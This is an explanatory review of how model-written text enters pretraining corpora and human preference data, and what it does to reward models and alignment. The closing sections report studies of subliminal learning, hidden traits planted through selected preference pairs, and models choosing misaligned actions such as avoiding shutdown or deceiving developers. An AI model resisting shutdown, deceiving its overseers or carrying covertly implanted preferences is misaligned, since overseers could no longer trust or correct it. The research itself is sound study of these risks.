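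If the models have a consistent habit, accumulation only slows the drift, because every batch pushes the average in the same direction. New human text stops the drift at a fixed distance from the truth. Dohmatob and colleagues studied this kind of error, assuming a difference between synthetic and real data that does not shrink as the corpus grows. With a model-written share of 1% and a single generation, the bias in the example is 0.01 words, which is too small to notice in a corpus of 10,000 sentences. With a million sentences, the standard error is also 0.01 words, and beyond that size the bias limits how much a larger corpus can improve the estimate.

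The word "collapse" also has two meanings here. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model collapses if its error keeps growing from one generation to the next. Dohmatob and colleagues also count it as collapse if the error merely stops falling as more data is added.

The web fits parts of both accounts. Old pages accumulate next to new ones, and people continue to write. But chatbot text has consistent patterns, such as recurring words and constructions, that do not average out. The unlabelled model-written text in current corpora probably shifts a model's style and coverage somewhat, without causing the runaway decline seen in the replacement experiments.

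### Text that developers generate on purpose

Synthetic data added deliberately can improve a model even when it makes up a third of the training data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web text and two kinds of synthetic text: web documents that a model had rephrased, and textbook-style material that a model had generated.

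Rephrased text alone was no better than ordinary web text. But with large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same validation loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The best share of rephrased text varied with the size of the model and the amount of data, and settled at around 30%. Models trained only on textbook-style text had notably higher loss in many subject areas, especially when the amount of data was small.

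Kang and colleagues found no sign of model collapse with rephrased text at the scales they tested, but mixtures with textbook-style text followed some of the patterns that the theory of collapse predicts. The source of the content may explain the difference. A rephrased document keeps most of the facts and the range of subjects of its human original, whereas a generated textbook contains only what the model has learned and tends to write about. The experiments cover only one generation, so they can't show what happens when later models rephrase the output of earlier ones.

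*BeyondWeb* (2025) also favours rephrasing. It recommends starting from good sources, matching the style of the new text to the way people will use the model, and keeping the results varied. Models trained up to 7.7 times faster on its rephrased data than on open web data, and 2.7 times faster than on an earlier synthetic dataset. DatologyAI, which made the comparison, selects training data for other companies, so it has an interest in the result. Both studies found that a small model can do the rephrasing. DatologyAI saw little benefit from generators above about 3 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found that those above about 8 billion were not necessarily better.

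These successes do not show that unlabelled model-written pages are harmless. A developer who makes synthetic data chooses the sources, can reject bad output and knows exactly how much there is. Nobody has done this for the product descriptions and search-engine articles that a crawl collects.

Experiments on fine-tuning, where a pretrained model learns a specific task from a much smaller dataset, suggest that the last few percent of human data are especially valuable. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (2024) replaced increasing shares of the human examples with synthetic ones while keeping the total fixed. Purely synthetic data always gave worse results than human data. With 5,000 examples, replacing 125 synthetic ones with human ones reliably improved fact-checking and question-answering models. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt found that synthetic data from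 several generators can preserve more of the diversity of a model's output than synthetic data from one.

### When the share matters

The title of the WildAI study asks what a model-written token is worth, and one can define this as an exchange rate. Let v be the number of human tokens that would improve a model as much as one model-written token. A corpus with D tokens and a model-written share a is then worth

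D(1 − a) + vDa

human tokens. Suppose a developer has a trillion tokens, models wrote 16% of them, and v is 0.5. The corpus is worth 920 billion human tokens. Removing all the model-written text would leave 840 billion, so a developer who can afford to train on everything should keep it. In that situation, filtering helps only if v is negative.

The answer changes if the developer has more text than it has the compute to train on. With a budget of 500 billion training tokens, a random sample of the corpus is worth 460 billion human tokens, and a sample of the human part is worth 500 billion. Every model-written token replaces a human one, so filtering helps whenever v is below 1. The same share and the same v therefore lead to opposite decisions, even without counting the human documents that an imperfect detector would throw away.

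Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo tried such filtering on FineWeb with a detector from the company UncovAI. Training on a smaller, all-human dataset gave better results than training on a larger one that included detected synthetic text. If each model trained on its whole dataset, v was negative in this test. But a detector also selects certain kinds of page. If it flagged mostly advertising copy, removing human advertising copy might have helped just as much. WildAI's labels make it possible to separate the two explanations by comparing human and model-written pages of the same format and topic.

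A single value of v may not describe a whole corpus. In the sentence-length example, suppose models wrote 30% of the text and their sentences are one word longer on average. With 10,000 sentences, the typical error is 0.32 words if the analyst keeps everything and 0.12 if the analyst keeps only the human part. With 100 sentences, the errors are 1.04 words and 1.20 words respectively, because chance matters more than bias in so small a sample. A pretraining corpus has billions of examples of ordinary English prose, where a model's habits can do harm and removing its text loses little useful data. It has far fewer examples of a rare language or an obscure technical subject, so there a developer may do better to keep model-written pages, provided that the models were competent in that language or subject.

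## How much supposedly human preference and instruction data comes from models?

Nobody has published an audit of a commercial preference dataset, so we don't know what share of the supposedly human judgements that AI companies buy comes from models. The closest evidence comes from studies of crowdworkers and survey participants. Estimates of their model use range from under 1% to over 80%, depending on the platform, the task and what the researchers counted.

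### Prompts, answers and judgements

A model can supply any part of a preference record: the prompt, the answers or the judgement between them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes a project in which ChatGPT users wrote the prompts, ChatGPT wrote the answers, and hundreds of contractors rated the answers for OpenAI. The answers had to come from ChatGPT because the purpose was to improve it, but the ratings were supposed to come from people. A contractor who copied ratings from a chatbot would therefore contaminate the data.

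Other developers use model judgements openly. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared four human-labelled preference datasets with two they made entirely with models. The table shows one of their synthetic datasets and two of the human-labelled ones.

| Dataset | Prompts | Answers | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers |
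| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit users' votes |
| Synthetic helpfulness set | A model based on Llama 3.1 8B | The same model | Qwen-3-32B |

Some datasets combine human and model judgements. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists 16 models and agents that labelled answer pairs. Its human annotators worked from a guideline that mentioned the use of language models, so even the human labels may have been made with a model's help.

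The share of preference data that is openly model-made depends heavily on whether you count pairs or dollars, because model labels are so cheap. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a helpfulness pair costs about one cent from models and $1.30 from people. Their 105,000 synthetic pairs cost about $1,100, and the same number of human pairs would cost about $137,000. A developer who spent 90% of a budget on human pairs and 10% on synthetic ones would get a dataset that was more than 93% synthetic. These prices also give contractors, and firms that employ them, a strong incentive to secretly use a model instead.

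The collection date of a dataset described as human helps indicate whether models produced any of it. Anthropic released HH in 2022, before ChatGPT, so its judgements almost certainly came from people. The company recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and later on Upwork. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), it didn't filter them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic states that outside platforms manage the workers who select preferred outputs. That statement describes the work Anthropic paid for, but can't establish that every worker judged without a model's help.

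### The summarisation study of 2023

For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) chose a task that is a lot of work for people but easy for chatbots. Around 1 June 2023, they paid MTurk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, and collected 46 different summaries from 44 workers.

GPTZero caught only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector. The human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that workers had written for an earlier study, before ChatGPT. The researchers generated 320 model-written summaries by giving ChatGPT the workers' instructions. The detector classified 99% of held-out summaries correctly, and 97% when the abstracts were also held out.

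The researchers counted 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as model-written when they accepted any score above 50%, and 15 (33%) when they required a score of about 98%. The range in their published estimate, 33–46%, therefore comes from the choice of threshold. Sampling error is larger, since the 95% intervals for the two figures together span 20% to 61%.

Keystroke records gave a partial check on the detector. Workers typed five of the summaries from start to finish and pasted text into the other 41. The detector labelled all five typed summaries as human, but on its own such a small sample is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 45%. Pasting alone is weak evidence of model use, because many workers pasted parts of the abstract and rearranged them. But 13 pasted summaries had little wording in common with the abstract, and the detector flagged 10 of those even at the strict threshold.

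Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues estimated a similar share in a follow-up with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reports an estimate of 33% from raw flags and 35% after correcting for the detector's errors. The team then divided 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging chatbot use. Without any measures, the estimate was 27.6%. A direct request not to use language models lowered it to 24.0%. Adding an obstacle, either showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste, lowered it to about 16%.

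Of 31 workers with strong signs of model use, such as leftover text from the ChatGPT website, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards. Rejecting the weakest summaries could raise the model-written share, because the summaries classified as model-written kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the human ones did (40% against 31%).

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports on a five-minute survey about drones, run in the summer of 2025. Participants counted as model users if they copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using a model. On Prolific, 8% of 50 participants counted as model users, compared with 84% of 49 on MTurk. The samples are small, and two fifths of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators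 may have run many of the accounts.

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar figure for Prolific from a larger sample. Among 928 participants in mid-2025, about 9% submitted answers that their recorded keystrokes could not have produced, despite measures to deter this. Some may have had help from another person rather than a model. The drop from about a third in 2023 doesn't show that workers became more honest, because the earlier task suited chatbots unusually well. In a survey of about 800 Prolific participants described by Stanford GSB, roughly a third said they had at some time used a model for open-ended questions. That is compatible with 9% using one in a particular study.

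AI agents can also complete surveys with no person involved. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents on ten platforms and puts agents at 11–16% on MTurk and at or below 1% everywhere else. The MTurk cases looked more like older scripted bots than AI agents, because they showed poor comprehension of the questions. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detection tool flagged all 125 test surveys completed by agents and none of the 124 completed by humans. Prolific created the tool, funded the study and employs its lead author. The political scientist Sean Westwood, who declined to collaborate, objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released the tool to them.

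*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Across seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. If the tests catch every agent, and people at home fail as rarely as people in a supervised room, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a share of agents of about 4% to 40%. Distracted participants probably fail more often, which would make these estimates too high.

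### Professional annotation firms

The evidence on companies that supply labels to AI developers consists of documents and testimony, which don't measure how much of the data comes from models. Cox spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor, which employed two of the three, says its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

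An earlier case involved Scale AI's work for Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by *Inc.* into a programme that was supposed to employ subject experts. Internal documents from 2023 and 2024 listed "GPT-generated thought processes" among the spam that contributors submitted. Scale AI disputed the story and said it had removed spam before anything reached customers. Because firms may remove spam before delivery, the number of workers dismissed is also a limited measure of how much model-written data customers receive. It can include workers whose labels were discarded, and it omits those who were never caught.

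The firms have also relied on weak detection methods. Scale AI's supervisors were advised to use ZeroGPT, a free detector. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects were told to avoid detectors as unreliable and to look instead for repeated words, telltale punctuation and very fast work.

### Why a click is hard to trace

These methods mostly need text, but a preference label is only one bit. If the order of the two answers is random, people and models will each choose the one on the left about half the time, so that rate can't distinguish them. A positive-unlabeled estimator would need pairs on which models always choose one answer and people sometimes choose the other, with enough labels on those pairs to measure the difference.

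Some projects also ask annotators to write a reason for their choice, which a detector can check. But these reasons are usually short, and Binoculars caught only 22% of 50-token model-written passages in the tests described earlier. A model may also have written the reason when a person made the choice. Xu and Malkin found that 67% of suspected model users got a multiple-choice comprehension question right, compared with 91% of other participants, although all three chatbots they tried answered it correctly. Apparently many people had pasted in model-written text for the written answers but clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves. Estimates based on written reasons could therefore greatly overstate the share of judgements made by models.

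The share of model-written answers in summarising and survey-writing tasks may overstate the share of preference labels that come from models, because someone who wants to save effort can click at random faster than they can consult a chatbot. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) warns that annotators will click at random if nobody monitors them, and a contractor told Cox of choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

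Behavioural records help in some cases:

- *Keystrokes* can reveal that an annotator copied both answers out of the labelling page, but a screenshot leaves no such trace. Blocking copy and paste also removes the evidence. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, 14% of responses arrived without any keystroke data, probably because participants had tampered with the page.
- *Response times* are popular but ambiguous. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model-written answers, 28 cited unusually fast completion as a sign. Xu and Malkin's suspected users were slower, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference could be chance. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* accepts a critic's demonstration that the timing patterns its authors had earlier read as signs of bots were insufficient.
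- *Planted questions* can separate the groups better. Xu and Malkin asked whom participants would like to have dinner with. Of 46 suspected model users, 16 named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. Such a question stops working once annotators know about it or models change their favourite guests.

### Estimating the share from agreement with a model

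If annotators copy a model's choices, their labels should agree with models more often than unaided human labels do. Choose a candidate model and have it judge every pair in the dataset. Let h be the rate at which unaided people agree with it, g the rate at which model-made labels agree with it, and r the rate in the dataset. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives the model-made share:

a = (r − h)/(g − h).

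Banerjee and colleagues provide realistic values. On helpfulness, their judge model agreed with two people on 72% and 76% of comparisons, and with a second model on 84%. Take h as 74% and g as 84%, and suppose that the labels in a purchased dataset agree with the candidate 76% of the time. The estimated model-made share is 20%, but modest changes in h or g alter it greatly:

| Unaided people agree with the candidate | Model-made labels agree with it | Estimated share |
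|---|---|---|
| 74% | 84% | 20% |
| 72% | 84% | 33% |
| 76% | 84% | 0% |
| 74% | 92% | 11% |

The last row is roughly what one would expect if the annotators had used the candidate itself. Even then, g would be below 100%, because models give slightly different verdicts when asked repeatedly.

The method needs a control group of people who label the same kind of pairs under supervision, and it assumes that honest annotators in the dataset agree with the candidate as often as that group does. More careful or better-qualified annotators might agree with a good model more often, and the formula would wrongly attribute the extra agreement to model use. With 10,000 purchased labels, sampling error in r adds a standard error of about four percentage points to the estimated share. Estimating h from a control group of 100 labels would add about 35 points, and reducing this to four points would take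 about 7,700 labels. Old data such as HH could supply human labels cheaply, but its answers came from much weaker models, and the candidate may have trained on those labels.

Careless annotators can hide model use completely. Suppose models made 20% of the labels, honest people made 70%, and people clicking at random made 10%. Random clicks agree with the candidate half the time, so overall agreement is 73.6% and the estimated share is −4%. The estimate can also be too high. If a chatbot's suggestions slightly swayed every annotator and raised agreement from 74% to 76%, the estimate would be 20% even though nobody had copied a verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* could measure this influence because one group of annotators had labelled the same quotations without suggestions.

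Agreement with a model suggests model use only if models agree with each other more than they agree with people, which isn't the case on every task. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of around 80% between people and models, and over 90% between models, which would leave a usable gap. But on summarisation, Banerjee and colleagues' judge agreed with the two people on 78% and 66% of comparisons, and with the second model on only 66%, so agreement with the candidate model would not be evidence of model use.

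Planting pairs on which people and models reliably disagree makes the estimate much more stable. Suppose supervised people choose the response models usually choose on 20% of such pairs, and models choose it on 90%. If annotators choose it 34% of the time, the estimated share is again 20%. With 400 planted labels, the standard error is 3.4 points, and a two-point error in the human rate shifts the estimate by about two points. The developer would have to find such pairs, keep them secret and replace them as models improve. The developer would also have to measure random clicking separately, because it looks like model use on these pairs.

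### Does new data avoid the problem?

Dolezal and colleagues expect new data to protect alignment training. This is convincing where the data come from an automatic environment, such as one that rewards code for passing its tests, because there is no annotator who could delegate the judgement to a model. It also holds for openly model-labelled data, where the developer knows which model made the labels.

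Data that people are supposed to produce is more likely to contain model output if it was collected recently. HH is relatively safe because its annotators worked before ChatGPT existed, while anyone labelling answers today can easily use a chatbot. Of the 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 38 had collected free-text answers to train machine-learning models, so text from undisclosed chatbot use can enter training sets without first appearing on the web.

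Model-written text can also enter preference data directly from the web. Stanford Human Preferences takes its questions, answers and votes from Reddit, and a new dataset built the same way would include any text chatbots had posted there.

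## What does a model-written share do to alignment data?

If chatbots secretly made some of the judgements in a preference dataset, the effect on a reward model trained on it depends on how many they made and how far their choices differ from people's. Model-written text, such as stories about how AI systems act, can also change a later model's behaviour even if it contains no judgements.

### Mixing two sets of preferences

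Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a reward and assumes that people choose answer A over answer B with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−d)),

where d is A's reward minus B's. Solving for the gap gives d = log(p/(1 − p)). If people choose A 90% of the time, the gap is log 9, or 2.20.

Now suppose that 30% of the labels for this pair come from a model that chooses A 60% of the time. A then wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81% of the recorded comparisons. The reward model still ranks A above B, but the inferred gap falls to 1.45.

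On another pair the order can reverse. If people choose A 40% of the time and the model chooses it 90% of the time, a model-made share of a gives a recorded preference of 0.4 + 0.5a. Above a share of 20%, A wins most comparisons although most people prefer B. In general, the recorded rate is

p + a(q − p),

where q is the model's rate of choosing A.

### Random flips and shared biases

An annotator who clicks at random chooses A half the time on every pair. If such clicks make up 20% of the labels, the effect is the same as reversing 10% of the labels at random. If the true preference for A is p and labels are flipped at rate ε, the recorded preference is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). As long as ε is below one half, this is closer to 50% than p is but on the same side of 50%, so a reward model can still learn the right order with enough labels.

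Random flips distort strong preferences the most. With a flip rate of 10%, no answer can win more than 90% of recorded comparisons. A 90% preference then gives a reward gap of 1.52 instead of 2.20, while a 99.9% preference gives 2.19 instead of 6.91. The reward model therefore learns a much smaller difference between a poor answer and one that almost everybody would reject, which could matter for safety.

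A shared bias pushes many labels in the same direction, so more data doesn't remove it. In the reversed pair above, a model-made share of 30% gives a recorded preference of 55% for A. With 100 labels, the standard error is five percentage points, so chance may hide the reversal. With 10,000 labels, it is half a point, and the reward model will almost certainly learn the wrong order. It will also apply what it learns to new answers. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that model judges often favour long-winded and flattering answers, and a reward model trained on their labels can pick up the same preferences.

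Reward models tolerate random labels fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced part of a training set with random labels and measured accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. With only random labels it was 53.2%, close to chance. Systematic shifts in the labels did little harm, leaving accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. The labels were ratings on a scale, and shifting a rating probably leaves the better answer ahead in most pairs.

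### Correcting for a known flip rate

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a recorded winner w and loser l, it minimises a loss ℓ(w, l), which is small when training has raised the probability of w relative to l. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, corrected this loss for random flips:

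ℓ_robust(w, l) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(w, l) − εℓ(l, w)] / (1 − 2ε).

To see why this works, let x be the loss when the pair is in the correct order and y the loss when it is reversed. With probability 1 − ε, the label is correct and the numerator is (1 − ε)x − εy. With probability ε, the label is wrong and the numerator is (1 − ε)y − εx. On average the y terms cancel, leaving (1 − 2ε)x. Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives x, the loss for the correct label.

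Correcting for flipped labels takes more data. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that at a flip rate of ε, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

The formula also needs the right value of ε. If a pair has many labels and A wins a fraction r of them, training with an assumed flip rate e leads to an inferred preference of (r − e)/(1 − 2e). This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, for a test with sensitivity 1 − e and false-positive rate e. Suppose the true preference is 90% and the true flip rate 10%, so that r is 82%:

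| Assumed flip rate | Inferred preference for A | Inferred reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 5% | 86% | 1.78 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 15% | 96% | 3.11 |
| 18% | 100% | Infinite |

Assuming too low a rate leaves some of the weakening in place, and assuming too high a rate exaggerates the preference. Real datasets usually have only one label per pair, so a flexible model could keep lowering the robust loss forever by making each recorded winner more and more likely. The theory's assumption that the gaps are limited in size rules this out.

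### Can the data reveal the flip rate?

A recorded preference of 82% could come from a true preference of 90% with a flip rate of 10%, a true preference of 82% with no flips, or a unanimous preference with a flip rate of 18%. The analyst needs outside knowledge or a further assumption to tell these apart, as when estimating the model-written share of a corpus.

The rate at which annotators disagree doesn't show whether they made mistakes or have different preferences. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that human labellers disagree about 25% of the time. That rate could arise if people's preferences split about 85 to 15 on a typical pair and nobody made mistakes, or if every pair had one right answer and annotators got it wrong about 15% of the time. Estimates of the "noise" in preference data have the same ambiguity. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy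 Preference* (2026) puts it at anything from minor to nearly 50% in public datasets.

Pairs on which everyone would agree can serve as an anchor set. If annotators choose the obviously wrong answer in 10% of these pairs, the flip rate on them is 10%. But the rate may be higher on harder pairs, and *Optimal Transport* argues that noise in preference data typically depends on the prompt.

Another way to detect flipped labels uses the fact that reward gaps add up in the Bradley–Terry model. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, A should beat C by 2. A flip rate of 10% shrinks the first two gaps to 0.78 each and the third to 1.42. The first two then add up to 1.55 instead of 1.42, and this mismatch is a sign of flipping. But an analyst would need about 3,300 labels on each of the three pairs for the mismatch to reach two standard errors, and people whose preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry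 model exactly could produce the same mismatch.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, consider it infeasible to estimate the flip rate precisely. They propose a loss that stays correct if the assumed flip rate is at least as high as the true one. This guarantee depends on their assumption that, without noise, one answer in each pair would always be preferred. Where people disagree, a high assumed rate overstates the majority. If 60% of people choose A and every label is correct, assuming a flip rate of 30% raises the inferred preference for A to 75%, and assuming 40% raises it to 100%. On a contested moral question, this would train the model to ignore a large minority.

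Ray Chowdhury and colleagues choose the rate by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out labels. On HH, Anthropic's preference dataset, they tried 10% to 40%, and 10% worked best. This does not mean that a tenth of HH's labels are wrong. Random errors in the held-out labels do little harm, because the most accurate model will still agree with those labels most often. If the errors come from a shared bias, cross-validation will select the model that best reproduces the bias.

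### How well the correction works

The correction works well when its assumptions hold. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had the small language model GPT-2 Large continue film reviews, and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs of continuations with a clear difference in sentiment and flipped 40% of the labels. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.99 on clean labels and 0.88 on the flipped labels, while robust DPO reached 0.99 on the flipped labels. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, the correction raised the average from 0.78 to 0.94.

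The gains were smaller on HH, where the flip rate is unknown. DPO improved the win rate of Llama 2 7B by 46% over its starting point, and robust DPO improved it by 51%.

Hidden model labels break the assumption that labels are equally likely to flip in either direction. Suppose again that models made 30% of the labels for the pair where people choose A 40% of the time and the model chooses A 90% of the time. A label that should have favoured B then has a 27% chance of being reversed, and one that should have favoured A has only a 3% chance. The overall flip rate is 17.4%. Even an analyst who knew this rate and applied the correction would move the inferred preference for A from 55% to 58%, further from the true 40%.

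An experiment with biased flips supports the same conclusion. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels in HH based on answer length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. Once the flip rate reached 20%, Dr.DPO, another method that explicitly models noise, did worse than ordinary DPO.

### Using model labels openly

A developer who knows which labels came from a model can measure the model's bias and correct for it. Frankel and colleagues start with a small set of pairs labelled by both people and a model, and a much larger set labelled only by the model. The first set shows how the two kinds of label differ. Correcting fully for the difference removes the bias but adds the sampling error of the small set. With a very large number of model labels, the best strength for the correction is

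B²/(B² + S/n),

where B is the model's bias, n the number of human labels, and S the part of the variation in human labels that the model's labels can't predict.

Their formula is for training updates, but it also applies to estimating the fraction of people who prefer A. Suppose the model's labels are off by five percentage points. With 100 human labels, the sampling error is also about five points, so the best strength is one half, and the typical error falls to about 3.5 points. With 10,000 human labels, the best strength is 99%. Human labels are therefore most useful where the model is biased, and *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes methods for choosing which comparisons to send to people. A developer can't do any of this with labels that a contractor secretly got from a chatbot, because it has filed them as human.

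### Judges that favour related models

Models that judge answers tend to favour their own. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they also favour answers from other models trained on their output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the copies against each other.

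For each pair of teachers, the preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both, as a percentage of that average. If two students are equally good, a score of 24% means that each wins 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Score |
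|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, different model | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

These scores come from using GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was nearly zero. That could mean neither judge is biased, or that each favors the other's student as much as its own, since the score measures only differences between judges.

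The bias rose as a teacher's answers made up more of the training data, and Li and colleagues found no threshold below which it disappeared. It was much weaker, at 5.2%, when the teachers supplied only preferences between answers, which the students learned from through DPO. Training on a model's answers seems to pass on far more of its taste than training on its preferences.

The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so the bias doesn't depend on recognising them. Style explains part of the bias, since the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits. The bias was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

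Suppose people find two developers' models equally good, but a fifth of the labels secretly come from a chatbot that is related to one of the models and picks it 62% of the time. That model will win 52.4% of comparisons. With 10,000 labels, this is almost five standard errors above 50%, so the models seem to differ in quality. When both answers come from the same model, the chatbot can't favour one by origin, but it can still favour the one closer to its own style. If a model related to the chatbot later evaluates a model trained on these labels, it may count the chatbot's style as an improvement.

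### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's preferences from text that seems to have nothing to do with them. They called this *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the design:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love owls, for example.
2. Have it continue short sequences of random-looking numbers.
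3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a student, which starts from the same base model, on the remaining sequences without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

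The proposed explanation depends on the two models sharing a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theory that if a student and teacher start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's output moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's, whatever the output is about. Cloud and colleagues found no reliable transfer between models with different starting weights.

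Tang and colleagues have since found that transfer can occur between different models but is much weaker. They used Pythia-160M, a very small model with variants that differ in starting weights and data order. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the target animal than any student in the control group. Among those, the median rise in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19% of students beat every control, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

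A filter based on meaning would probably miss the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and vanished when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on context. A student trained under Qwen's usual system prompt named wolves up to 50% of the time when tested with that prompt and at most 20% of the time with a ChatGPT prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

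Feng and colleagues dispute the first finding. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size, transfer fell steadily as the adapter grew. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher that favored cats, a student trained with the smallest adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. More distinct examples strengthened the effect. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in Pythia while training all the weights, so the effect isn't confined to LoRA, though it does seem fragile in the original number experiment. The students in these experiments also learned from a single teacher's output, which is very different from a crawl in which many models wrote part of the text.

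Preference data can also carry hidden traits. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, a method that scores each pair in an existing preference dataset by how much an instruction such as "love owls" would shift a model towards the recorded winner. Training on the highest-scoring pairs passes the trait on. They observed this with 15,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences. An audit of authorship would find almost no model-written text or model-made labels in those Reddit pairs, because the model only chose which ones to keep.

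### Documents about AI in pretraining

The subject of model-written text can matter more than its total amount. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. For two of the models, they added about 1% more data in the form of synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and stories. One model's documents described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's described them behaving badly. The researchers filtered most discussion of AI out of a third model's corpus.

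The researchers then told each model it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers.

| Training data | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
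| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last column is more informative because the synthetic documents did not cover its scenarios. The good examples helped in those scenarios too, but the bad ones made no difference.

All four models then went through the same further training, with supervised examples and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model given good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the first set of scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model given bad examples chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

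The synthetic documents made up about 1% of all the training text, but roughly a tenth of the text about AI, judging by how much the researchers' broad filter removed. Adding just 500 million tokens of good examples at the end of pretraining gave a rate of 15% after the further training, close to the 13% for a model trained on ten times as much throughout. An estimate of the model-written share of a whole corpus would not show a concentration like this.

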